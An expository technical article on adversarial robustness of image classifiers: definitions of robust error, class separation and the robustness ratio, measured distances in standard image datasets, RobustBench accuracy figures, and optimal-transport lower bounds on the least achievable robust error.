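# Robust classification within a perturbation radius: robust error, balanced distributions and lower bounds

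## Robust error, the perturbation radius and the distance between classes

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as a digit to an image or "spam" to an email. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, so that a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, trace the problem back to early work on spam filters and credit Szegedy and co-workers with the term. The field grew quickly after Szegedy's group published pairs of images that a person could not tell apart but a neural network labelled differently.

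A classifier is robust at an input if no alteration up to a given size, called the perturbation radius, makes its output wrong. Theorists who study robustness ask how often a classifier must fail at a given radius, and how much data or how large a network it takes to fail less often. The answers depend largely on how large the radius is compared with the distance between the classes, and on how evenly the data distribution spreads its probability. The alterations are made to the inputs of a trained classifier, and tampering with the training data is a separate subject.

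### The ball and the two errors

An input is a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d). For a greyscale image these are the pixel brightnesses, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The l-infinity norm measures a perturbation by its largest change to any single coordinate:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = the largest of |x′₁ − x₁|, …, |x′_d − x_d|

The l-infinity ball of radius δ around x is the set of points whose perturbation has at most that size:

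B(x, δ) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ }

The l-infinity ball of radius δ around x contains every input reachable from x by changing each coordinate by at most δ. All the coordinates may change at once. In one dimension the ball is an interval of length 2δ, in two a square, and in three a cube. A radius means little unless the norm is given, because the same perturbation can have different sizes in different norms. If every pixel of a 28 × 28 image changes by 0.1, the perturbation has l-infinity size 0.1 but Euclidean length 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

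Now let P be the distribution that produces labelled examples (x, y), and f a classifier. The robust error of f at radius δ, also called robust test error, is

R(f, δ) = Pr [ some x′ in B(x, δ) has f(x′) ≠ y ], with (x, y) drawn from P

The robust error of a classifier f is the probability that, for a randomly drawn labelled example, f gives at least one point within δ of the example a label other than the example's own. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) defines robust error this way. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) writes it as the average of a maximum, which is 1 if the ball of radius δ around the example contains a wrongly labelled point and 0 otherwise. The two definitions are equivalent.

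A classifier counts as wrong at x if it misclassifies even one point in the ball around x. As Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, the definition depends on whether such a point exists, not on whether anyone can find it. A particular attack can fail to find one that exists, so an experiment that relies on it may underestimate the robust error on the examples it tries but cannot overestimate it.

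The robust training error replaces the distribution by a fixed list of N examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N):

R̂(f, δ) = (1/N) × the number of i for which some x′ in B(xᵢ, δ) has f(x′) ≠ yᵢ

The robust training error is the fraction of training examples that have a point within distance δ that the classifier mislabels. It can be zero while the robust test error is large, because the balls of radius δ around the N training examples may cover very little of the region where new examples fall.

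At radius zero the ball around x contains only x, so both quantities reduce to their ordinary versions, and R(f, 0) is the clean error. As δ grows, the ball keeps every point it already had, including any that f labels wrongly, so the robust error never falls. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into the clean error plus a "boundary error", the probability that f labels x correctly while x lies within δ of the boundary where f changes its output. The clean error does not depend on δ, so all the growth comes from the boundary error.

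### Why the original label is the one to compare with

The formula compares f(x′) with y, the label of the original input. Other papers use other comparisons, sometimes under the same name. Diochnos and colleagues sort the definitions by what f(x′) has to match: f(x), the prediction before the perturbation ("prediction change"); the true label of x, as in the formula above ("corrupted instance"); or the true label of the perturbed point x′ ("error region").

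Prediction change measures stability and ignores correctness. At radius zero, the prediction-change error is zero for every classifier, however inaccurate, and for a constant classifier it is zero at every radius. No theorem could therefore prove a positive lower bound on this error for all classifiers. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls a classifier "robust" at x if its output stays the same throughout the ball, and "astute" if the output is also correct. Robust accuracy in the sense used here is what that paper calls astuteness.

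*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) does not use the error-region version because perturbed points usually have no labels to compare with. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer it because, under the corrupted-instance version, even the true labelling function can have positive error. Their example is a parity function on strings of bits, which equals 1 when the number of ones in certain positions is odd. Flipping a bit in any of those positions changes the true label, so at a radius of one bit the true function has a robust error of 1.

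The choice of definition can change the results a good deal. Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on conjunctions (functions that output 1 only when every bit in a chosen set is 1), with inputs drawn uniformly from all bit strings. Suppose a learned conjunction checks 20 bits and the true one checks 4. By their formulas, changing the learned function's prediction takes about 10 bit flips on average, while reaching a string on which the two functions disagree takes at most 5 on average.

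According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), the right notion depends on the learning problem and on the guarantee one wants. For classes that lie more than 2δ apart, the parity objection loses its force: no point within δ of an example belongs to the other class, so the true classes never disagree with the comparison. When the classes lie closer than that, the corrupted-instance definition counts the conflict as error that nobody can avoid, and that unavoidable part is itself something to compute. The version with the original label also needs nothing beyond an ordinary labelled dataset. (Gourdeau and colleagues call it "constant in the ball", a name that suggests prediction change. Their formula compares with the true label of x, and Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, confirm that it is the corrupted-instance definition.)

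### Separation and the robustness ratio

Let A be the set of inputs with label −1 and B the set with label +1. The classes are 2ε-separated if

‖a − b‖∞ ≥ 2ε for every a in A and every b in B

Any two points with different labels are then at least 2ε apart, and ε is half the separation. The half is convenient because each of two opposite points carries its own ball. Balls of radius δ around them cannot meet as long as δ is less than ε. The natural measure of difficulty is therefore the robustness ratio

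ρ = δ/ε

that is, the radius divided by half the separation.

If ρ is below 1, labeling each point with the nearer class gives a perfect robust classifier. If a point a in A is moved to some x′ within δ, its distance from A is at most δ, which is less than ε, and its distance from B is at least 2ε − δ, which is more than ε. The nearer class is still A, so the label is still right. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of classes and any distance measure. The proof does not show how to learn such a classifier from examples, or how large a network would have to be to represent it.

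When ρ is above 1, no classifier can be robust on every point, provided ε is exactly half the smallest distance between opposite classes and not an underestimate. Some pair of opposite points then has overlapping balls, and any label a classifier gives in the overlap is wrong for one of the two. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, therefore treat the range from 0 to 1 as the whole range in which a network can be robust on every point of a training set. When ρ = 1, the balls around the closest pair both contain the midpoint of the pair if they include their surface, as they do here. Kim and colleagues use balls without their surface, which don't overlap at ρ = 1, but they show that even then no continuous function can output the correct label value throughout both balls.

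A ratio above 1 means that no classifier can have zero robust error on the training set. The ratio is much less informative for a distribution, because the overlapping pairs may be rare, and the robust error they force is then small. The amount of probability near the overlap matters as much as whether an overlap exists.

Kim and colleagues also explain why only the ratio matters, not δ and ε separately. Multiplying all inputs by a positive number c multiplies both the separation and the radius by c, so ρ stays the same. If a network was robust on the original data, dividing its first-layer weights by c makes it robust on the scaled data without changing the number of parameters. Whether a radius of 0.03 is small or large therefore depends on how far apart the classes are in the same units.

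Some papers use "separation" for the full distance between classes and others for half that distance, which can mislead anyone comparing them. The letters used for these quantities also vary.

| Work | Term | Distance between classes | Letter for the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | ε-separated | at least ε | δ |
| Yang and colleagues | r-separated | at least 2r | ε |
| Kim and colleagues | separation constant ε | exactly 2ε for the closest pair | μ |

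Li and colleagues then assume 2ε-separated classes in their theorems, so their ε matches the usage here. Yang and colleagues use half the distance in their theorem, but the "separation" they measure on image datasets is the full distance, and confusing the two makes ρ wrong by a factor of two.

### An example with two points

In a one-dimensional example, class −1 consists of the point 0.3 and class +1 of the point 0.7, each with probability one half. The distance between the classes is 0.4, so ε = 0.2. The classifier outputs +1 for inputs above 0.5 and −1 otherwise.

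At δ = 0.1 the ratio is 0.5. The balls are the intervals from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.8. The threshold lies between them, so every point in each ball gets the right label and the robust error is 0.

At δ = 0.25 the ratio is 1.25. The balls now run from 0.05 to 0.55 and from 0.45 to 0.95, overlapping between 0.45 and 0.55. An adversary, the imagined opponent who picks the perturbation, can move 0.3 up to 0.55, where the output is +1, and 0.7 down to 0.45, where it is −1. The threshold then errs on both points, so its robust error is 1 although its clean error is 0. A classifier that always outputs +1 errs only on 0.3, because no perturbation changes its output, and its robust error is one half. No classifier can have a lower robust error, because 0.5 lies in both balls and any label a classifier gives it is wrong for one of the two points.

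At this radius, a threshold at 0.56 has the same robust error as the constant classifier, one half. It classifies every perturbation of the point 0.3 within the radius correctly, but some perturbations of the point 0.7 cross the threshold. It classifies both points correctly when they are unperturbed.

| Radius δ | Ratio ρ | Threshold at 0.5 | Threshold at 0.56 | Constant +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
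| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Zhang and colleagues give a continuous version of the same effect. Inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the label alternates from one strip of width δ to the next. The classifier that follows the strips has clean error 0 and robust error 1. The constant classifier has clean and robust error of one half, and no classifier has a lower robust error in this example.

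The constant classifier also gives an upper bound on the least achievable robust error. With two classes, a classifier that always outputs the more common label errs exactly on the other class, at every radius, so the bound is the smaller class's share. It is 0.5 for equal shares and 0.1 for shares of 0.9 and 0.1, even if the adversary can turn any input into any other. Pydi and Jog's exact formula for the least robust error implies the same bound. For class shares in the ratio T to 1, with T at least 1, the formula gives the smaller class's share, 1/(T + 1), multiplied by a factor of at most 1.

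The limit applies only to the best classifier. Other classifiers can exceed it, as the threshold with robust error 1 does. The limit also helps in judging how strong a lower bound is. A proof that robust error must be at least 0.1 is weak for two equal classes but the strongest possible for classes with shares of 0.9 and 0.1.

"Balanced" has two meanings in this literature. A distribution is class-balanced if every class has the same probability, and μ-balanced if every region of its support has at least μ times its probability under the uniform distribution. A distribution can have either property without the other.

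### What a lower bound establishes

A lower bound establishes, by proof or computation, that a quantity cannot fall below a stated value under stated assumptions. It applies to every method of a certain kind, including those nobody has tried. Results on robustness bound three different quantities, and what they rule out differs greatly.

One kind of lower bound applies to every classifier, so that R(f, δ) ≥ b for every function f, however complicated. The bound b depends only on the distribution and the radius, so more data or a larger network can't reduce the robust error below b. For 2ε-separated classes with δ below ε, b can't be above zero, because the nearest-class rule has zero robust error. Conversely, Pydi and Jog state that zero robust error is possible only if the supports of the two classes, the regions where their examples can fall, are at least 2δ apart.

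The number of examples can also limit robust accuracy. A learning algorithm turns n labelled examples into a classifier, but n may be too small to identify a good robust classifier even if one exists. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for two classes with bell-shaped distributions, every learning algorithm given fewer than a certain number of examples has an expected robust error close to one half, which a constant classifier achieves without any data.

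The last is network size. Even if a good classifier exists and data is unlimited, networks with too few parameters cannot represent that classifier. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on the size needed for low robust test error, and Kim and colleagues prove one for zero robust training error. Both are worst-case results. Below a certain size, every network fails on some dataset or distribution of the stated kind, but a particular real dataset may well be easier.

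Bounds on data and network size are usually given as rates of growth. The notation Ω(√N) means "at least some positive constant times √N, once N is large". Such a bound does not give a parameter count for a particular network unless the constant is known.

Most of the size bounds concern ReLU networks, which pass their input through a series of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases), and replaces every negative result with zero. This last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The final layer computes a weighted sum without the replacement, and for two classes its sign can serve as the label. The network size is the number of parameters. Kim and colleagues count every weight and bias, including zeros, so a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has (2 + 1) × 3 + (3 + 1) × 1 =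 13 parameters. Li and colleagues count only nonzero connections, which can give a far smaller size when many weights are zero. Kim and colleagues check that their main conclusion holds under either count.

Proving that small networks fail requires a measure of how varied the functions in a family are. One such measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, threshold classifiers on a line, which output +1 above the threshold and −1 below it, have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, but for any two points, such as 0.3 and 0.7, they cannot label the smaller +1 and the larger −1.

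Suppose that ReLU networks with at most P parameters can fit any labels on N distinct points. Their VC dimension is then at least N. A classical theorem of Goldberg and Jerrum, which Kim and colleagues use, limits this dimension to a constant times P², so P must be at least of order √N. This lower bound applies to fitting labels at radius zero. The proofs of several size bounds for robust classifiers first show that robustness forces the networks to label a larger set of points in every possible way, then apply the same argument.

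## Image datasets whose classes lie far apart compared with the radius

The robustness ratio of a finite set of labelled images is the radius divided by half the distance between the two closest images with different labels. Yang and colleagues measured this distance in four standard datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains digits from photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from some of the classes of ImageNet, a much larger collection.

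### The measured distances

For each training and test image, Yang and colleagues searched the training set for the nearest image of another class, using the l-infinity norm and pixel values from 0 to 1. The smallest distance between training images of different classes is the full separation 2ε, so the ratio ρ is 2δ divided by that distance. The radii are the ones experimenters usually use for each dataset.

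| Dataset | Radius δ | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Ratio ρ (training set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.29 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.66 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.06 |

All four ratios are below 1. On CIFAR-10, the usual radius would have to more than triple, to 0.106, before the balls around two training images of different classes could touch.

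The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet hold only after a few images are removed. One SVHN image appears twice in the training set, once labeled 1 and once labeled 5. The distance between the copies is zero, so every classifier is wrong on one of them. In another very close pair, one image is plainly mislabeled. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images to get the figure of 0.094. From Restricted ImageNet they removed three images that each appear twice, once labeled as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy images. With the duplicates left in, no classifier could be robust on the whole training set at any radius, but they would cause only three unavoidable errors among 257,748 examples.

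Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) repeated the measurement in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*. Their results agree with the table to within 0.001 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but for Restricted ImageNet they found 0.235 instead of 0.180. They also measured CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and found a smallest distance of 0.067 between training images of different classes. At the usual radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, the ratio of twice the radius to this distance is 0.94, so the classes are barely far enough apart.

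Non-image datasets can need much more cleaning before their classes are separated. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, studied datasets of the kind used for decision trees, such as records of a bank's marketing calls. In most of them, they had to remove some points, though fewer than 12%, before opposite classes lay at least 0.1 apart.

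### A robust classifier built from distances

If the whole classes are 2ε-separated, not just the sampled images, the nearest-class rule has zero robust error at every radius below ε. Yang and colleagues prove this using a function that also changes at a bounded rate. The bounded rate matters because neural networks compute continuous functions and then round the outputs to a label.

With A and B as before the classes labelled −1 and +1, let dist(x, A) be the distance from x to the nearest point of A. Define

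f(x) = [dist(x, A) − dist(x, B)] / 2ε

and label x by the sign of f(x). The label is +1 where B is nearer and −1 where A is nearer.

Suppose an adversary moves x to x′. By the triangle inequality, dist(x′, A) is at most dist(x, A) + ‖x′ − x‖∞, because one can go from x′ back to x and from there to A. The same holds with x and x′ exchanged. The distance to A therefore changes by at most ‖x′ − x‖∞, and so does the distance to B. The numerator of f changes by at most twice that amount, and dividing by 2ε gives

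|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ‖x′ − x‖∞ / ε

A function with such a limit on its rate of change is called Lipschitz, and the limit, here 1/ε, is its Lipschitz constant.

A point b in B is at distance zero from B and at least 2ε from A, so f(b) is at least 1. A perturbation of size δ lowers f by at most ρ = δ/ε, so the perturbed value is at least 1 − ρ. This is positive whenever ρ is below 1, so the label stays +1. For a point of A, the same argument gives a value of at most −(1 − ρ). No perturbation of size up to δ changes any label, so the robust error is zero.

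In the one-dimensional example with classes at 0.3 and 0.7, ε = 0.2 and f(x) = (x − 0.5)/0.2 between the two points, so f(0.7) = 1. An adversary with radius 0.1 can move the point from 0.7 to 0.6, where f equals 0.5, or 1 − ρ.

With more than two classes, the classifier computes dist(x, class)/ε for every class and picks the class with the smallest score. Before perturbation, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2, and the perturbation changes each score by at most ρ. Yang and colleagues state the theorem for radius ε, but their inequalities allow a tie at that radius, so the guarantee requires a radius strictly below ε.

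The proof establishes that the classifier exists if someone knows A and B completely. Representing it can take a very large network.

### The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, trained networks fall well short of perfect robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public ranking of image classifiers by robust accuracy. They score each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, some of which use the network's internals while others only query its output. They also accept results from attacks tailored to a particular network.

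The first entry in their model list for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 is a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024), with a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard et al., 2024) reports a higher score under AutoAttack, 75.28%, for a version of that network modified after training to replace every internal signal value close to its average with the average. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 98 RobustBench networks for this task, still gives 75.28% as the top score. The newest of those networks date from 2024.

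The RobustBench model list, however, has the modified network at 73.10%, slightly below the original. A second network with the same modification also scores lower there than its unmodified version, 68.94% against 71.07%. Replacing a range of values with a constant removes the gradient that many attacks follow, and Croce and colleagues warn that defences which do this often make such attacks harder without making the network much more robust. This may explain the discrepancy, but that is a guess. It is safest to put the best robust accuracy at around 74%, and the robust error therefore at around 26%.

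Robust accuracy has improved slowly. On the same list, the 2019 network of Zhang and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 53.08%, the best entry from 2020 has 65.87%, and the best from 2023 has 71.07%. A network with ordinary training has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero.

The ratio ρ does not predict these difficulties. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, which used a weaker attack and older training methods, the best robust accuracies were about 99% on MNIST, 82% on Restricted ImageNet, 63% on SVHN and 52% on CIFAR-10. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have nearly the same ratio but had the highest and lowest accuracies. Accuracy was higher on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, even though SVHN's ratio is more than twice as large.

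Standard networks can fit the test images robustly. Yang and colleagues showed this by training networks on the test sets, which nobody can do in practice. Accuracy on attacked test images was 99.99% on CIFAR-10, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.98% on MNIST. Some setting of the weights therefore classifies nearly all of these images correctly under the attack they used.

Without that advantage, the networks learned the training images but did much worse on new ones. Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network by adversarial training, which perturbs each training image to fool the current network and then trains the network on the perturbed image. The network reached about 93% robust accuracy on the training set and 43.5% on the test set. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap for most of the methods they tried. With the method of Zhang and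 colleagues, it raised robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. The methods that kept the network's output from changing quickly around the images were also the most robust, as the proof would suggest.

### From the sample to new images

The theorem applies to whole classes, meaning every input that can occur with a given label, but the measurements cover only about 50,000 images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say their results do not imply perfect robust accuracy on the distribution. They argue that close pairs from different classes must at least be rare, since even the test images lie far from training images of other classes. They also argue that a robust classifier for the distribution exists if the data represent the full classes well.

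Adding examples can reduce the smallest distance between classes but cannot increase it. In all four datasets, the minimum distance within the training set is smaller than the minimum from test to training images, as expected, because the training set contains more pairs. In high dimensions, a sample can look widely separated even when the classes touch, which is a harder problem.

For example, take inputs with 3,072 coordinates, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). Suppose they are spread evenly over the cube where each coordinate runs from 0 to 1, and the label depends only on whether the first coordinate exceeds 0.5. The classes touch, so their separation is zero. Two random inputs differ by at most 0.5 in a given coordinate with probability 0.75, and in all of them with probability 0.75 to the power 3,072, which is less than 1 in 10³⁸⁰. A sample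 of 50,000 contains about 1.25 billion pairs, so its smallest distance will almost certainly be above 0.5. At δ = 0.031 the measured ratio would be below 0.13, better than for CIFAR-10. Yet the true labelling has a robust error of 0.062, because that fraction of inputs lies within δ of the other class.

A similar effect appears in real images, although they are far from evenly spread over a cube. Yang and colleagues replaced the labels of each dataset with random ones and measured the distances again. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between training images with different labels fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which still gives a ratio of about 0.5. The distance-based classifier would therefore be perfectly robust on this randomly labelled training set, although no classifier could predict such labels for new images. Yang and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the real classes are better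 separated than arbitrary groups of images. That is right for the minimum distance, but the average distance from a training image to the nearest one with another label hardly changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. On SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the random labels did destroy the separation, reducing the minimum distances to 0.012 and zero.

A ratio below 1 in a sample is thus weak evidence about the distribution. But it rules out one explanation for the errors on CIFAR-10, that the usual radius is large enough for known images of different classes to be perturbed into the same image.

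In the proof, the distance-based classifier works with an input of class B that is at distance zero from B. In practice, distances can only be measured to the training images, and a new photograph of a horse is not at distance zero from the horses in the training set. The rule then becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image. This classifier is robust at a new image if the nearest training image of another class is more than 2δ farther away than the nearest one of the right class, but a large distance to the other classes doesn't guarantee this.

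Park and colleagues found that the condition often fails even at radius zero. For many CIFAR-10 test images, the nearest training image in the l-infinity norm belongs to the wrong class. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, they report 81.77% on CIFAR-10, 21.08% on MNIST and 95.47% on CIFAR-100. They label these figures as accuracies in their table but treat them as error rates in their text. Only the second reading is plausible, since comparing raw pixels could hardly identify one of a hundred classes 95% of the time. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be wrong on 90% of images, so the nearest-neighbour classifier does only slightly better.

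They propose a stronger condition called alignment, which requires the largest distance within any class to be smaller than the smallest distance between classes. Every image is then closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so the nearest-neighbour rule can't fail. All the datasets they measured violate this condition by a wide margin. The largest distance within a class is 1.0, the maximum possible, because some pixel is black in one image and white in another of the same class.

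Park and colleagues show that the classifier in the existence proof gives almost no guidance on how to learn a good one from a sample. They also conclude, contrary to Yang and colleagues, that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent in the pixels, but their evidence does not establish this. Alignment is sufficient for the nearest-neighbour rule to work, and the failure of alignment counts against that rule. A classifier that uses something other than pixel distance could still be accurate and robust, and the networks at the top of RobustBench, with over 93% clean accuracy, already do far better than nearest neighbours.

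### Perturbed images that people misread

Some of the remaining error on CIFAR-10 may come from the benchmark, which scores the network's answer against the label of the original image. This is fair only if the perturbed image still shows the same thing.

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images, then fitted formulas that predict performance from network size, dataset size and image quality. The fitted curves level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and artificial images as good as real ones. Getting close to that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their record network. This prediction is fragile because it extends far beyond the data, and the plateau depends on the form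 of the fitted curve.

To find out where the missing 10% might come from, they examined the 2,629 of the 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had succeeded against their network. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the perturbed versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Most of the rest were too ambiguous to recognise.

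If people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole perturbed test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. Bartoldson and colleagues take the match as support for both figures. But the human figure comes from three raters who knew the project, and from perturbations designed to fool one particular network. Perturbations designed to fool people might succeed more often. The raters also did worse on the perturbed images than on the originals, by 25% on average, so the photographs' low resolution cannot explain all their errors.

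The invalid images also complicate the idea of separation. Suppose changing a photograph of a horse by at most 8/255 per pixel makes it look to everyone like a deer. If a camera could also produce the changed picture from a real deer, the two classes are at most 8/255 apart, and the ratio for the distribution is at least 2, compared with 0.29 for the training set. It is unknown how often real photographs come that close to another class, and so how much robust error the overlap forces.

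Invalid images account for about 28% of the record network's errors. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed them from the test set, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. The other 1,902 errors are on images that, by the study's rule, people could still recognise.

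## Overlapping perturbation balls: the least error any classifier can reach

Two examples with different labels conflict if they are at most 2δ apart. Their balls of radius δ then overlap, so every classifier makes a robust error on at least one of the two.

Conflicting pairs give a lower bound on the robust error, provided no example appears in two of them. If a dataset of 100 examples contains 12 such pairs, every classifier has a robust error of at least 12/100 on it. The pairs can't share examples because one example can conflict with many others. A mislabelled example close to fifty examples of the other class produces fifty conflicts but forces only one error, since a classifier can get that example wrong and the other fifty right.

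The largest collection of separate conflicting pairs gives the best bound of this kind. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that for two classes with equal shares, some classifier reaches this bound. Their theorem also covers continuous distributions, where there are no individual examples to count.

### A matching by hand

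Let class +1 consist of the points 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and class −1 of the points 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2, each with probability 1/6. At δ = 0.1, two points of opposite classes conflict if they are at most 0.2 apart. The conflicting pairs are 0.1 and 0.2, and 0.5 and 0.6. All other pairs from opposite classes are at least 0.3 apart. These two conflicting pairs share no point, so every classifier errs on at least two of the six points.

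A classifier that outputs +1 below a threshold of 1.05 and −1 above it errs on exactly two of the six points, 0.2 and 0.6. It is correct throughout the balls around the other four. The smallest achievable robust error is therefore 2/6.

| Radius δ | Separate conflicting pairs | Least robust error |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| from 0.05 to just below 0.15 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 0.15 and above | 3 | 1/2 |

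The first step comes at a robustness ratio ρ of 1. The height of each step depends on how many additional separate pairs conflict at that radius.

### Optimal transport and the theorem

Optimal transport studies the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another, like sand from several heaps into several holes. Let P₊ and P₋ be the distributions of inputs in classes +1 and −1. A coupling of the two is a joint distribution of pairs (X, X′) in which X on its own follows P₊ and X′ on its own follows P₋. If each class consists of n equally likely examples, any one-to-one pairing between the classes defines a coupling. A coupling can also split the probability of one example among several partners.

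A cost function assigns a price to pairing x with x′. The optimal transport cost is the smallest average price that any coupling achieves. In the best-known version the price is the distance from x to x′. Bhagoji and colleagues instead use a price of 0 if the two balls meet and 1 if they do not, so the cost is

C = the minimum over all couplings of Pr [ ‖X − X′‖∞ > 2δ ]

Their theorem states that, for two classes with equal shares,

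the least robust error over all classifiers = (1 − C)/2

In the example at δ = 0.1, the optimal coupling pairs 0.1 with 0.2 and 0.5 with 0.6, which leaves 0.9 paired with 1.2. The first two pairs count as 0 and the third as 1, so the average is C = 1/3 and the least error is 1/3, as before.

To prove the lower bound, fix any classifier and any coupling, and draw a pair (X, X′). If the two inputs are within 2δ of each other, the classifier can be robustly right on at most one of them. Otherwise it can be right on both. Averaging over pairs, the robust accuracies on the two classes add up to at most 1 + C, where C is the probability that the two inputs are more than 2δ apart. The overall robust accuracy is half that sum, so the robust error is at least (1 − C)/2.

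The harder half of the theorem is that some classifier reaches the bound. For finite lists, as Bhagoji and colleagues note, this is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem for bipartite graphs. It equates the largest number of conflicting pairs that share no example with the smallest number of examples needed to include at least one from every conflicting pair. A classifier can accept errors on exactly those examples. The remaining examples from opposite classes are more than 2δ apart, so the nearest-class rule labels all of their balls correctly.

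The examples to give up can be found from a largest collection of separate pairs:

1. Mark every class +1 example that has no partner.
2. Mark every class −1 example that conflicts with a marked class +1 example.
3. Mark the partners of those class −1 examples, and repeat from step 2 until nothing new turns up.
4. Give up the marked class −1 examples and the unmarked class +1 examples.

Every marked class −1 example has a partner. If one did not, shifting partners along the chain that led to it would produce an extra pair, so the original collection would not have been the largest. Step 4 therefore discards exactly one member of each pair. No conflict remains, because any class −1 example in conflict with a marked class +1 example is also marked.

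In the example, 0.9 has no partner and no conflicts, so the marking stops at once. The resulting classifier errs on 0.1 and 0.5, for instance by assigning +1 only between 0.75 and 1.05. Its error is 2/6, the same as for the threshold at 1.05, so the best classifier need not be unique.

For continuous distributions, Bhagoji and colleagues follow the same kind of chain through the pairs of a cheapest coupling. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a shorter proof based on a theorem of Strassen:

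C = the maximum over sets A of [ P₊(A) − P₋(A enlarged by 2δ) ]

A class +1 input in A adds to C unless it is paired with a class −1 input within 2δ of it. If class −1 has less probability within 2δ of A than class +1 has in A, the difference must add to C. In the example, the set that contains only 0.9 has probability 1/3 under class +1, and class −1 has no probability within 0.2 of it, which again gives C = 1/3.

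Pydi and Jog also work out several continuous cases in one dimension, including two classes spread evenly over intervals. Suppose class +1 covers the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 and class −1 the interval from 0 to 1. The best classifier outputs +1 within δ of the shorter interval and −1 elsewhere. It is always right on class +1 and loses every class −1 input within 2δ of the shorter interval, a fraction of 0.2 + 4δ. The least robust error is half of that, 0.1 + 2δ, until it reaches one half at δ = 0.2. (The theorem as printed omits the half, which their general formula requires.)

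The least error is one half exactly when a coupling exists in which no pair is more than 2δ apart. When δ = 0, C is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two classes' probabilities for any one set, and the formula gives the smallest possible clean error.

A cruder bound uses ordinary distances. If W is the smallest average distance between partners, the least robust error is at least (1 − W/(2δ))/2. In the six-point example, W is 1/6, and at δ = 0.1 this bound is 0.08, while the true least error is 0.33. Pydi and Jog think such bounds are often too loose to use, so they compute C itself.

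### Who moves first

Robust error is defined with the adversary responding to the classifier. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog prove that, for inputs that are lists of numbers, the best achievable error is the same if the adversary commits to a plan first and the defender chooses a classifier knowing that plan. The adversary has a fixed plan that forces at least this error on every classifier.

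In the six-point example at δ = 0.1, the adversary's plan is to move the points at 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.15, and those at 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.55. Even a classifier designed with full knowledge of this plan receives one example of each class at 0.15 and one of each at 0.55, so it misclassifies two of the six. In general, the adversary makes the two classes overlap as much as the radius allows, which leaves an ordinary classification problem without an adversary.

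Some earlier lower bounds depend on a classifier's clean error, which is its error on unperturbed inputs. They use the fact that in certain high-dimensional spaces, most of the probability lies near even a modest set of misclassified inputs. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that their bound does not depend on clean error, so it can be positive even when some classifier has a clean error of zero. It also applies at every radius, whereas the earlier bounds are informative only above a critical radius.

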